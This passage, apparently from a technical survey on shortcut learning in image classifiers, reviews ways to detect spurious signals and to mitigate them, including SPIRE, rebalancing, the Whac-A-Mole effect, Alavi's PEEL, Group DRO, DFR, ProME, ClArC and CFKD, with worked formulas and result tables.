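A map of image regions cannot isolate a signal that consists of spatial frequencies. Wang and colleagues search for such signals by keeping only some of an image's frequencies and checking how well a trained network still recognises the class. They start with large blocks of frequencies, keep the combinations that give the lowest loss, and then search within those combinations using smaller blocks.

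The clearest example was the ImageNet class "window screen". A ResNet18 recognised 66% of the complete test images but 94% of the images with only the selected frequencies, so the rest of the picture made the class harder for the network to recognise.

Searching for combinations also finds signals that testing one frequency at a time would miss. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the search found strong frequency signals for six classes, while an earlier method based on single frequencies found them for two. Searching all of ImageNet took about 220 hours, compared with an estimated 8,500 hours for the earlier method.

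A high score on filtered images shows that the selected frequencies are sufficient for classification, but the network may also use other information. A compact transformer recognised most "window screen" images from the selected frequencies alone, but it did better with the complete images. The effect of these signals depends on the test images. Networks did better on classes with strong frequency signals when the test images had noise or blur, but worse when they were cartoons, paintings or other renditions, which have different textures.

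### Large pretrained models

Neuhaus and colleagues also tested whether training on more data reduces reliance on these signals. They selected 100 of their signals and collected 75 photographs of each without the class object. For each signal, they calculated an AUC for how well a model's predicted probability distinguished these photographs from real examples of the class. The table gives the average AUC over the 100 signals.

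| Model | Training data | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | About 21,000 ImageNet classes, then 1,000 | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L (CLIP) | Two billion captioned images, then ImageNet | 0.879 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | About 21,000 ImageNet classes, then 1,000 | 0.917 |

More training data helped, but the kind of data also mattered. The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for several of the signals, including bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a model trained on it learns to tell them apart from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. Training on two billion captioned images improved ConvNeXt-L less. After the additional training, models still relied heavily on the signals for some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop".

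These scores may unfairly favor some models, because the researchers chose photographs that at least two of four particular networks had misclassified. This puts those networks and similar ones at a disadvantage.

The models in this comparison date from 2023 or earlier, but newer vision-language models also rely on shortcut signals, as the SpuriVerse collection showed in 2025. In 2026, Cajas and colleagues found signs of demographic attributes in the embeddings of large pretrained networks, including the medical vision-language model MedSigLIP, although this shows only that the networks encode those attributes. Larger training sets have reduced reliance on known ImageNet signals but have not removed it. There is no comparable measurement of how reliance has changed across recent vision-language models.

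### What a negative result is worth

Editing the signal in test images gives the clearest evidence that a classifier does not rely on it. If moving a patch changes none of 1,000 predictions, the true rate of change is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the tested signal, in the tested form and on similar images. A classifier that relies on two redundant signals may also give the same answer when the tester removes only one of them.

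| Test | What it means if the test finds nothing |
|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | Strong reliance is unlikely if there are many conflicting images. With only 50, a loss of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. |
| Adding and removing the signal | Reliance on this signal is unlikely, provided the edit is realistic and the tester tries both directions. |
| Diffusion counterfactuals | The same applies, but only if the generator really adds or removes the signal. |
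| Brown's shortcut test | The encoded attribute is probably not causing the differences in error, within the range of encoding strengths tested. |
| Probes and embedding tests | If the embeddings contained no trace of the signal, a classifier using only them could not rely on it. In practice, a detector may simply have missed it. |
| Attribution maps and SpRAy | Very little, especially if the signal is diffuse or missing from the inspected images. |
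| OSCAR and shortcut groups | Reliance on the chosen attribute is less likely, but other attributes remain untested. |
| ImageNet search | Little, because people reviewed only ten components per class, all from one network. |
| Frequency filtering | The search found no small set of frequencies that was sufficient. The classifier may still use a larger set or a different kind of signal. |

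## Removing or randomising the signal in the training images

If a classifier relies on a signal, the most direct remedy is to change the training images so that the signal no longer predicts the label. There are five ways to do this. They are listed here in rough order of preference, with their effect on the alignment rate when there are two balanced classes:

1. Collect the images of both classes in the same way. Collection then no longer ties the signal to the label, so $\rho$ is about 0.5 unless the correlation also exists in the world.
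2. Process all images identically. This adds no new signal, but if a signal is already in the files, $\rho$ falls only if the processing destroys it.
3. Erase the signal from every image. Nothing is left to match the label, so $\rho$ has no value.
4. Randomise the signal by choosing its value for each image without regard to the label. $\rho$ becomes 0.5.
5. Rebalance the groups by discarding or weighting images. $\rho$ becomes 0.5 in the smaller or weighted dataset, but the images themselves stay the same.

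The first two methods can remove signals that nobody has noticed, while the others usually require someone to have already identified the signal. Rebalancing comes last because it wastes data.

### Collecting and processing the classes alike

Collecting images of every class in the same way means using the same equipment, in the same places, over the same period. The Henry Ford X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 came close to this. But this method can't remove a correlation that exists in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. It may also be impossible for a rare disease if most cases come from a few specialist hospitals.

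Processing every image the same way takes less work, but it can leave earlier differences in place. For example, saving every GenImage file as a JPEG compresses the real photographs for a second time but the generated images for the first.

### Erasing the signal

Erasing a signal can leave a trace that predicts the label just as well. In the patch example, a grey box covering each white patch would be in the same corner as the patch, so it would match the label at the same rate. Covering both corners of every image avoids this problem but also hides anything else in those corners.

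*Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) automates the erasing of small signals, even unknown ones. It places a second network, the lens, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens selects which pixels to change and another generates the replacement. The classifier is trained to predict the label, and the lens is trained to make it fail. The lens is penalised if it changes more than a set share of the image, so it does best by removing small features that the classifier relies on heavily.

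They planted signals in CIFAR-10 and in greyscale ImageNet pictures of geese and pelicans. The table gives accuracy on clean images.

| Training images | Without lens | With lens |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no signal | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose colour gives the class | 28.5% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, dot whose position gives the class | 41.9% | 69.0% |
| Geese and pelicans, no signal | 78.9% | 76.1% |
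| Geese and pelicans, small logo | 51.9% | 74.1% |
| Geese and pelicans, watermark across the image | 52.4% | 61.0% |

The lens was much less effective against the watermark, which covers the whole picture. Its performance also depended on the share of pixels it was allowed to change. For the dot with a varying position, the best setting was about 2.5%, roughly the size of the dot, and much higher settings made the lens damage the content. Müller and colleagues also tried the method on chest X-rays, but they had no clean test set and could only compare attribution maps, which is weak evidence.

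### Randomising the signal with SPIRE

Randomising avoids the problem of traces if every image goes through the same editing process, because the traces are then equally common in both classes. It works only as well as the edits do. If a fraction $f$ of the edits succeed and the rest leave the signal unchanged, the new alignment rate is

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = 0.5f + \rho(1-f).$$

Starting from 0.95, a method that fails on half the images gives a rate of 0.725.

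Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, calculate how many edited images to add to the training set. They trained a classifier on COCO, a collection of photographs with the objects outlined. It recognised tennis rackets in 86.6% of the racket pictures that also showed people, but in only 41.2% of those without people. When the researchers hid the people in pictures that contained both a person and a racket, 63% of the predictions changed.

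Their method, SPIRE, adds edited copies until rackets and people are independent. Take 200 pictures, half with a racket, where the presence of a person matches the presence of a racket 90% of the time:

| Picture contains | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

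From the 90 pictures with both a person and a racket, SPIRE makes 40 copies with the person removed and 40 with the racket removed. From the 90 with neither, it makes 40 copies with a racket added and 40 with a person added. Half of the copies with a removed object and half of those with an added object contain a racket, so traces of the editing don't predict the label.

The last column shows an older method that removes one of the two objects at random from each picture. Afterwards, 62% of pictures with a person contain a racket, compared with 33% of pictures without a person, so the person still helps predict the racket.

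SPIRE can't always prevent the traces of its edits from revealing whether a picture contains a racket. If people and rackets rarely appeared together, SPIRE would have to add objects to make pictures with both and remove objects to make pictures with neither. Every copy with an added object would then contain a racket, and no copy with a removed object would.

The same problem arises when editing can't change the label. In one experiment, the classifier had to distinguish runways from streets, and aeroplanes were the signal. Removing an aeroplane doesn't turn a runway into a street, so SPIRE removed aeroplanes wherever they appeared and added them everywhere else. The grey boxes left by removal were then as strongly correlated with runways as the aeroplanes had been. Even so, average precision on balanced data rose from 48.9% to 83.2%, while on the original distribution it fell from 95.0%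 to 92.8%.

In the full COCO dataset, Plumb and colleagues found 29 pairs of objects where hiding one changed at least 40% of the predictions for the other. Correcting these together raised average precision on balanced data only from 46.2% to 47.3%. One pair was toothbrushes and people, but people were as common in pictures with toothbrushes as in COCO overall, so rebalancing would change almost nothing for that pair.

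### The cost of rebalancing

A dataset of 10,000 images with an alignment rate of 0.95 has 9,500 aligned images and 500 conflicting ones. Subsampling keeps all 500 conflicting images and a random 500 of the aligned ones, which leaves 1,000 images and discards 90% of the data.

Weighting keeps every image but gives each conflicting one 19 times the weight of an aligned one, because $500 \times 19 = 9{,}500$. The cost is easier to see from the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted images that would give an average of about the same precision:

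$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(9{,}500 + 500 \times 19)^2}{9{,}500 + 500 \times 19^2} = 1{,}900.$$

Weighting makes better use of the data than subsampling, but a large network can still memorise the 500 conflicting images. At an alignment rate of 0.99, subsampling leaves 200 images and weighting requires a factor of 99, and at a rate of 1.00 neither method works.

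The work of removing or randomising signals multiplies when there are several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, created UrbanCars to study two signals at once. Each picture shows a car against a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of city cars have a city background, such as an alley, and 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and with animals such as cows at the same 95% rates.

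The two signals, background and object, are independent within each class, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the images, or ten of the 4,000 training images in each class. Subsampling to balance all eight combinations of car, background and object would leave only 80 of the 8,000 images.

### Fixing one signal can worsen reliance on another

Li and colleagues compared ordinary training on UrbanCars with training on subsamples that balance one or both signals. The first column below gives estimated accuracy on the training distribution. The other columns give accuracy on images with misleading signals minus that estimate, in percentage points.

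| Training data | Same-distribution accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background balanced | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object balanced | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both balanced | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing the background more than tripled the drop in accuracy from a misleading object, and balancing the object nearly quadrupled the drop from a misleading background. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-a-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. Balancing also left a smaller training set, which may explain part of the effect but not all of it, because the drop from a misleading object still rose to about 27 points when they balanced the background with two other methods that kept every image.

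Balancing the background still raised accuracy on images where both signals are misleading from 28.4% to 56.8%, and balancing the object raised it to 30.7%. Whether rebalancing helped therefore depends on which images matter.

Methods that infer the signal from the errors of a partly trained network had similar trouble. The network relied mainly on the background after one pass through the data, but about equally on the background and the object after two. The inferred signal therefore depended on when the researchers stopped training.

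Li and colleagues also found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. To measure how much classifiers rely on the watermark, they built ImageNet-W by adding a similar transparent watermark to every validation picture. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Larger networks and those with more training data lost less accuracy, but all the networks tested were affected. CLIP's accuracy on cartons rose by 12 to 16 points, possibly because its training images from the web also include watermarked cartons.

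The evidence for the Whac-a-Mole effect is much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on ImageNet pictures with altered textures reduced reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised carton accuracy by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

To avoid the effect, Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each kind of edit. Another small classifier estimates which edit a new image most resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the method reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with a same-distribution accuracy of 96.7%. It doesn't require labels for the signals, but someone has to know what they are and how to edit them.

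*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that testing a model only for reliance on the corrected signal does not show whether it has switched to another, unknown signal. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once in transformers, but still lists the effect of interactions between them as unknown.

### Alavi's rule for several signals

Alavi explains the effect with a simple linear model. The content and each signal are yes/no cues that are independent within each class. The content points to the right label with probability $p$ and signal $j$ with probability $\rho_j$, so their log-odds are

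$$s_c = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad s_j = \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}.$$

With unlimited data, ordinary training gives each cue a weight that matches its log-odds, as in the additive rule for content and signal. Randomising a signal in every training image reduces its weight to zero. For a group of images whose content points to the right label, the margin is therefore

$$M = s_c + \sum_{\text{aligned}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j,$$

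where the sums include only signals that have not been randomised. The classifier gets the group right if and only if $M > 0$. In other words, the content must outweigh the net evidence of the remaining signals against it.

For example, suppose the content predicts the correct label 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 80%. Their log-odds are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table gives the margin for each group.

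| Randomised signals | Neither misleads | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.53 | 0.64 | 3.76 | −2.13 |
| Watermark | 5.14 | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
| Background | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Both | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The classifier initially labels images with a misleading background correctly because the watermark supports the content. Randomising the watermark removes that support, and the classifier then mislabels them. In general, randomising an aligned signal $j$ changes a group's labels from correct to incorrect exactly when $0 < M \le s_j$.

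The lowest margin in each row still rises from −2.13 to −0.75 or 0.81, so accuracy in the worst group can't fall in this model. Randomising the background alone makes every margin positive, because the content outweighs the watermark. Starting with the strongest signal is therefore best, and the weakest ones can sometimes be left unchanged.

### Experiments with exact edits

To test the rule on neural networks, Alavi added four signals to CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. Because a program inserted the signals, Alavi could randomise them exactly.

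A ResNet-18 with ordinary training scored 99.2% on the same-distribution test and 0.0% in the worst group. Randomising all four signals in the training images raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%. The remaining errors mostly reflect the difficulty of the task, because the content alone supported only about 73% accuracy. Same-distribution accuracy also fell to 73.0%, so anyone comparing the classifiers on that test alone would have chosen the worse one.

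The Whac-a-Mole effect was large, with accuracy falling by 32.7 points on average when Alavi randomised an aligned signal while another signal still misled the classifier. The rule predicted the direction of 97.6% of the statistically significant changes. It was less accurate for groups whose misleading signals had all been randomised already. Randomising another signal should not have affected these groups, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, mostly because the aligned signals had been correcting errors on pictures with unclear content.

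The second experiment used real photographs. Alavi rebuilt Waterbirds with a semi-transparent watermark that matched the label 90% of the time, in addition to the background at 95%, and trained a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet:

| Randomised signals | Background misleads | Watermark misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
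| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Randomising either signal made the other more harmful but still raised worst-group accuracy. Same-distribution accuracy fell only slightly, from 98.9% to 98.5%, because this network recognises birds much more easily than the other network recognised the small cats and dogs.

These results depend on editing every training image. In simulations of the linear model with half the images edited, the randomised signals kept some of their weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

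### How many damaged images training can tolerate

An edit can damage the content while the image keeps its label, for example if a program replaces a background and paints over the bird. Suppose a fraction $\delta$ of the edits reverse the content in this way. The content then matches the label with probability

$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta = p - \delta(2p-1).$$

Let $R$ be the sum of the log-odds of the remaining signals, and let $\sigma(R) = 1/(1+e^{-R})$ convert it back to a probability. The worst group stays correct as long as $p_\delta > \sigma(R)$, so the damaged fraction must be below

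$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p-1}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, the tolerance depends heavily on what remains:

- If no signal remains, $\sigma(R) = 0.5$ and $\delta^* = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5$.
- If one signal with $\rho = 0.8$ remains, $\delta^* = (0.9-0.8)/0.8 = 0.125$.
- If one signal with $\rho = 0.95$ remains, the formula gives a negative number. The worst group is already wrong, so no amount of damage is tolerable.

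Unequal classes reduce the tolerance further. In the Waterbirds experiment, Alavi replaced some birds with birds of the other class. When only the background was randomised, the formula for balanced classes gave a tolerance of 10%, but damaging 5% of the images cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Waterbirds make up only 21% of that dataset, and correcting for this lowers the predicted tolerance to 3%. Alavi derived the correction after seeing the result, so this experiment isn't an independent test of it. For the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as damage increased, without the sharp threshold that the linear model predicts.

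If the content and the remaining signals all match the label perfectly in the undamaged images, a single damaged image can make a classifier fail. In that image, the content contradicts the label but the remaining signals still agree with it, so a linear classifier can fit every example by ignoring the content. In one simulation, one damaged example among 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. If the training set also included one genuine image with a misleading signal, the classifier would still use the content.

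Alavi's procedure for finding and randomising signals, PEEL, therefore includes a check for damage. PEEL measures how much each candidate edit changes the classifier's score, checks 50 images made with each promising edit, and retrains with the edits that pass. It repeats this until no remaining candidate changes the score more than harmless edits such as mirroring do. On Waterbirds with a watermark, PEEL matched the 98.2% obtained by randomising both signals directly. Without the check, it also accepted an edit that swapped the birds, and worst-group accuracy was 85.6%.

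Automatic checks that an edit preserves the class can be unreliable. Alavi also trained a network to generate edits that changed the classifier's predictions, and accepted an edit if CLIP still recognised the class. This check accepted 79% of the edits that had destroyed the content in the cat and dog pictures and 92% of those in the bird pictures. Some accepted edits covered most of the picture with stripes. Training on the accepted edits did not reliably improve worst-group accuracy on either dataset.

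### Machine-generated edits

Exact edits are possible only when the signal is a separate layer of the image. For other datasets, Alavi had AI models propose and make the edits. One model described the pictures that were hard for the classifier and those it classified most confidently, and a language model suggested how the settings of the two groups differed. An image generator then added or removed the suggested features. In an easier version, the language model only had to match its suggestions to exact edits the benchmark already provided.

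The table gives worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is a dataset of AI-generated pictures of dog breeds in different locations, and the two versions connect breeds and locations differently.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
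| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | – | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | – | 46.5% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% |

Generated edits helped on five of the six datasets but did much worse than exact edits wherever both were available. They changed the birds or cars themselves in at most 0.3% of the edited training images. The main problem was that they often failed to change the signal. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the true background, though some were meant to change something else. Alavi used no generated edits that targeted the watermark, and none of the three image editors tried could reliably add or remove it.

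With exact edits, the editing method also beat Group DRO, JTT and DFR on all three datasets where such edits exist. Those three methods change how the model is trained and use group labels. The comparison favours the editing method, because its edits could be made with the tools used to construct the benchmarks.

On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the signal was the person's gender. Editing gender in an image also alters the face and often the hair. In one of three runs, the check rejected the direct gender edit and kept two others, "beard" and a sports stadium. Retraining with those edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.0%, compared with 43.5% without them. The other two runs kept no edits and returned the ordinary classifier, so the run that kept edits accounts for the whole drop in the average.

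### Redundant signals

PEEL measures changes in the score because a test that counts changed predictions can miss signals that duplicate one another. Suppose a classifier uses eight signals, each with an alignment rate of 0.95 and log-odds of 2.94. If all eight are aligned, they contribute 23.6 to the score. Reversing any one of them lowers this to 17.7, but the predicted label stays the same because the other seven outweigh the reversed signal.

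Alavi tested this by adding four more signals to the cat and dog pictures. Randomising any one of the eight changed at most 1.3% of predictions. In three of five runs, a test based on changed predictions found no signals, and the classifier did not change. The test based on scores found all eight signals in every run, and the retrained classifiers reached an average worst-group accuracy of 71.2%.

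Randomising only four of the eight signals did not protect against the other four. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on images where only those other four signals were misleading, in various combinations.

### Surgical tools and lighting

*Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) uses randomisation in training a model that marks where it is safe or dangerous to cut in video of gallbladder operations. The training data came from 136 institutions in 37 countries, but experienced surgeons everywhere put their tools in the safe zone and point the light at it, so more data of the same kind would contain the same two signals. If a less experienced surgeon put a tool in the wrong place, the model might mark that place as safe.

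To measure reliance on the tools, the researchers selected pairs of video frames in which the tools had moved but the background had hardly changed. They compared the model's markings on the two frames with the Dice score, which is 1 for identical markings and 0 for no overlap. They then retrained the model on images with extra tools pasted in random positions:

| Pasted into each training image | Average consistency | Lowest of 23 clips |
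|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.873 | 0.668 |
| One tool | 0.893 | 0.698 |
| Two tools | 0.908 | 0.765 |
| Three tools | 0.897 | 0.780 |
| Two black tool shapes | 0.879 | 0.652 |

Black shapes barely helped, even though they hide about as much of the image as real tools, so the benefit must come mostly from the tools' appearance and not from covering part of the image. Pasting in tools makes tool position less informative but doesn't fully randomise it, because the original tools stay where they were. This may be one reason the improvement was modest. Four or six of the 23 clips showed no improvement (the paper gives both figures), and Protserov and colleagues found no clear cause.

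Adding bright spots at random positions during training reduced the effect of simulated lights on the predictions. Without the added spots, a simulated light in the predicted safe zone caused about 5% of the pixels marked dangerous to be marked safe instead. With them, this fell to 1.5%. Training and testing used the same kind of simulated light, so the improvement may be smaller with real lamps.

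A model could be consistent but wrong if it made the same mistake on both frames, so the researchers also compared the markings with those of human annotators. Accuracy was about the same as before or slightly better. The researchers had not expected a large gain, because the tools and lights in the test images were also in their usual places. Measuring the practical benefit would require operations by less experienced surgeons, which the study did not include.

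## Training a reliable classifier when the signal cannot be removed

Some signals cannot be removed from the images. The link between waterbirds and water exists in nature, and a hospital's tissue stain colours every pixel of its slides. In such cases, the developer can change the training method instead. The choice of method depends on the information available. The most useful information is a group label for each image, which records both the class and the signal value, such as "blond" and "man".

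Researchers developed many of these methods on Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes/no labels. The usual task is to recognise blond hair, and gender predicts the label because few of the blond people are men. Blond men are the smallest group in the training set, with 1,387 of 162,770 images, while the smallest training group in Waterbirds has 56 images. Some of CelebA's labels are inconsistent or wrong, so its accuracy ceiling is also below 100%.

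### Group DRO

In ordinary training, blond men contribute less than 1% of the average loss on CelebA. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds, minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

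where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. Training only on the group that is currently worst would be unstable, so the algorithm gives every group a weight $w_g$ and updates it at each step:

$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta_w L_g}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta_w L_k}}.$$

It then adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g w_g L_g$. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2.1. With $\eta_w = 0.1$, one update changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would change them to 0.12 and 0.88.

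This method can fail when the network memorises its training images. Once a large network has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land, every group's training loss is close to zero and the group weights make little difference. Sagawa and colleagues therefore use strong weight decay and stop training early. They also add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because small groups tend to generalise worse. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.1 for a group of 100 images and 0.01 for a group of 10,000. The added constant increases the weight of small groups without changing the gradient of any group's loss.

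### Deep feature reweighting

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. Its last layer, which turns features into class scores, may simply give the background too much weight. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced in 2022, freezes the earlier layers and refits the last one on data in which every group counts equally:

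$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell\big(h(z_i), y_i\big) + \gamma\|h\|^2.$$

In this formula, $G$ is the number of groups, $n_g$ is the number of refitting images in group $g$, $z_i$ is the list of frozen features for image $i$, $h$ is the new last layer, and $\gamma$ sets the penalty on large weights. Only the images used for refitting need group labels.

The images used to refit the last layer should be new to the network. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) refitted the last layer of the same networks on either training or validation images. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. On CelebA, the figures were much closer, at 87.6% and 89.4%. The networks had probably memorised the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so those images no longer showed which features help on new images.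 Memorisation probably mattered less on CelebA, where the smallest training group is 25 times as large.

### Without group labels for the training images

Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, infers which training images conflict. It uses the tendency of networks to learn an easy signal first:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a few passes through the data.
2. Collect the training images that it gets wrong, which should mostly be conflicting ones.
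3. Train a second network with those images repeated many times.

Later methods infer the groups differently. XRM uses no group labels, while SSA uses a validation set with group labels to infer the groups of the training images.

ProME also needs group labels for the validation images only. It has five steps:

1. Train a network for a few passes, classifying each image by comparing its features $z$ with a prototype $\mu_c$, the average feature list of each class $c$.
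2. Calculate each training image's margin, $\cos(z, \mu_y) - \cos(z, \mu_{\text{other}})$, which is low if the image resembles the other class.
3. Divide the training images into two halves at the median margin.
4. Continue training with two penalties. One is the variance of the loss between the halves. The other is large if rescaling the network's scores would quickly reduce the loss on either half.
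5. Save the network at several points, refit the last layer of each saved version with DFR on the validation images, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on those images.

Conflicting images should have low margins because their backgrounds resemble those of the other class. In a sample of Waterbirds test images, 68% of the low-margin images and 1% of the high-margin ones were conflicting. Splitting images by margin is less informative on the training set, where only 5% of images conflict. Even if all of these fell in the low-margin half, they would make up only 10% of it.

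The table gives published worst-group accuracies, which Wang and colleagues collected from the original papers.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| XRM with Group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training, and validation to choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% |
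| SSA | Validation, to fit and choose | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| DFR | Validation, to fit and choose | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME | Validation, to fit and choose | 93.1% | 89.3% |

The papers used different procedures, so differences of a point or two mean little. Most of ProME's benefit on Waterbirds seems to come from refitting the last layer. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the earlier steps. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before refitting, but only from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. After refitting, the version without the penalties reached 90.7%, slightly above the matching version with them, at 90.3%. On CelebA, choosing among several saved networks after refitting raised worst-group accuracy to 89.3%, from 86.9% with a single saved network.

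### A known signal direction inside the network

If the developer can label a sample of images for the signal, it may be possible to locate the signal among the network's features. Let $a$ be the list of numbers that one layer computes for an image, and let $q$ be 1 if the image has the signal and 0 if it doesn't. The direction of the signal is

$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, q)}{\operatorname{var}(q)},$$

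scaled to length 1. Before scaling, this is simply the average of $a$ for images with the signal minus the average for images without it. The calculation uses images from a single class, because otherwise the difference would include the content that distinguishes the classes.

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use this direction. Its projection version, which Anders and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a step after the chosen layer:

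$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top \bar z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\bar z$ is the average of $a$ for images without the signal. The step gives every image the same value along $v$ and leaves everything at right angles to $v$ unchanged. If $v = (1, 0)$ and $\bar z = (0.5, 2)$, the features $(3, 4)$ become $(0.5, 4)$. The later layers may then need further training.

Dreyer and colleagues added a penalty version in 2024, which retrains the network with the loss

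$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\big(\nabla_a\left[m \cdot f(a)\right] \cdot v\big)^2.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $f(a)$ is the list of class scores that the later layers calculate from $a$, and $m$ gives the classes different weights or signs. The gradient measures how much the scores would change if $a$ moved slightly in each direction, so the penalty discourages scores that change when $a$ moves along $v$. If the later layers amount to a single weighted sum with weights $w$, the penalty is proportional to $(w \cdot v)^2$.

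Both versions assume the signal lies along one direction and the content is perpendicular to it. If the two overlap, removing the signal removes some of the content too. The calculation also needs at least one class that includes images both with and without the signal.

### An expert who judges altered images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't require anyone to name the signal or label groups. It starts with a classifier that may rely on a shortcut:

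1. Use a diffusion model to change each image slightly, until the classifier's prediction switches to the other class.
2. Ask an expert whether the altered image really shows the other class.
3. If it doesn't, add it to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose a classifier for smiles relies on a watermark that is usually darker in pictures of smiling people. The diffusion model might make the classifier predict "smiling" by darkening the watermark without changing the mouth. The expert still sees an unsmiling face, so the altered picture becomes a conflicting image in the training set. CFKD can therefore work even at an alignment rate of 100%. Most of the work is generating the images and having an expert judge them. With many classes, CFKD needs alterations for many pairs of classes.

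### A comparison with very few conflicting images

Earlier evaluations of Group DRO and DFR often used datasets with hundreds of images in each conflicting group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested DFR, Group DRO, both ClArC versions and CFKD with far fewer. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut signal |
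|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Background brightness |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without cancer | Colour cast from one of two hospitals |
| Follicles | Early or growing ovarian follicle | Follicle size |

Every dataset except Follicles has two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the signal matches the label in 98% of images, and each of the two groups where they conflict has 8 training and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two signal values and the other is split 98 to 2, so only one group is that small. Follicles has 1,507 images in all, with 93 training images in its smallest group.

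A ResNet-18 was trained from scratch on each version, and every correction was applied to the same network. Each cell in the table lists average-group accuracy, which is the mean over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy. Every method except CFKD received the true group labels. The last row averages the nine rows above it.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | ClArC projection | ClArC penalty | CFKD |
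|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
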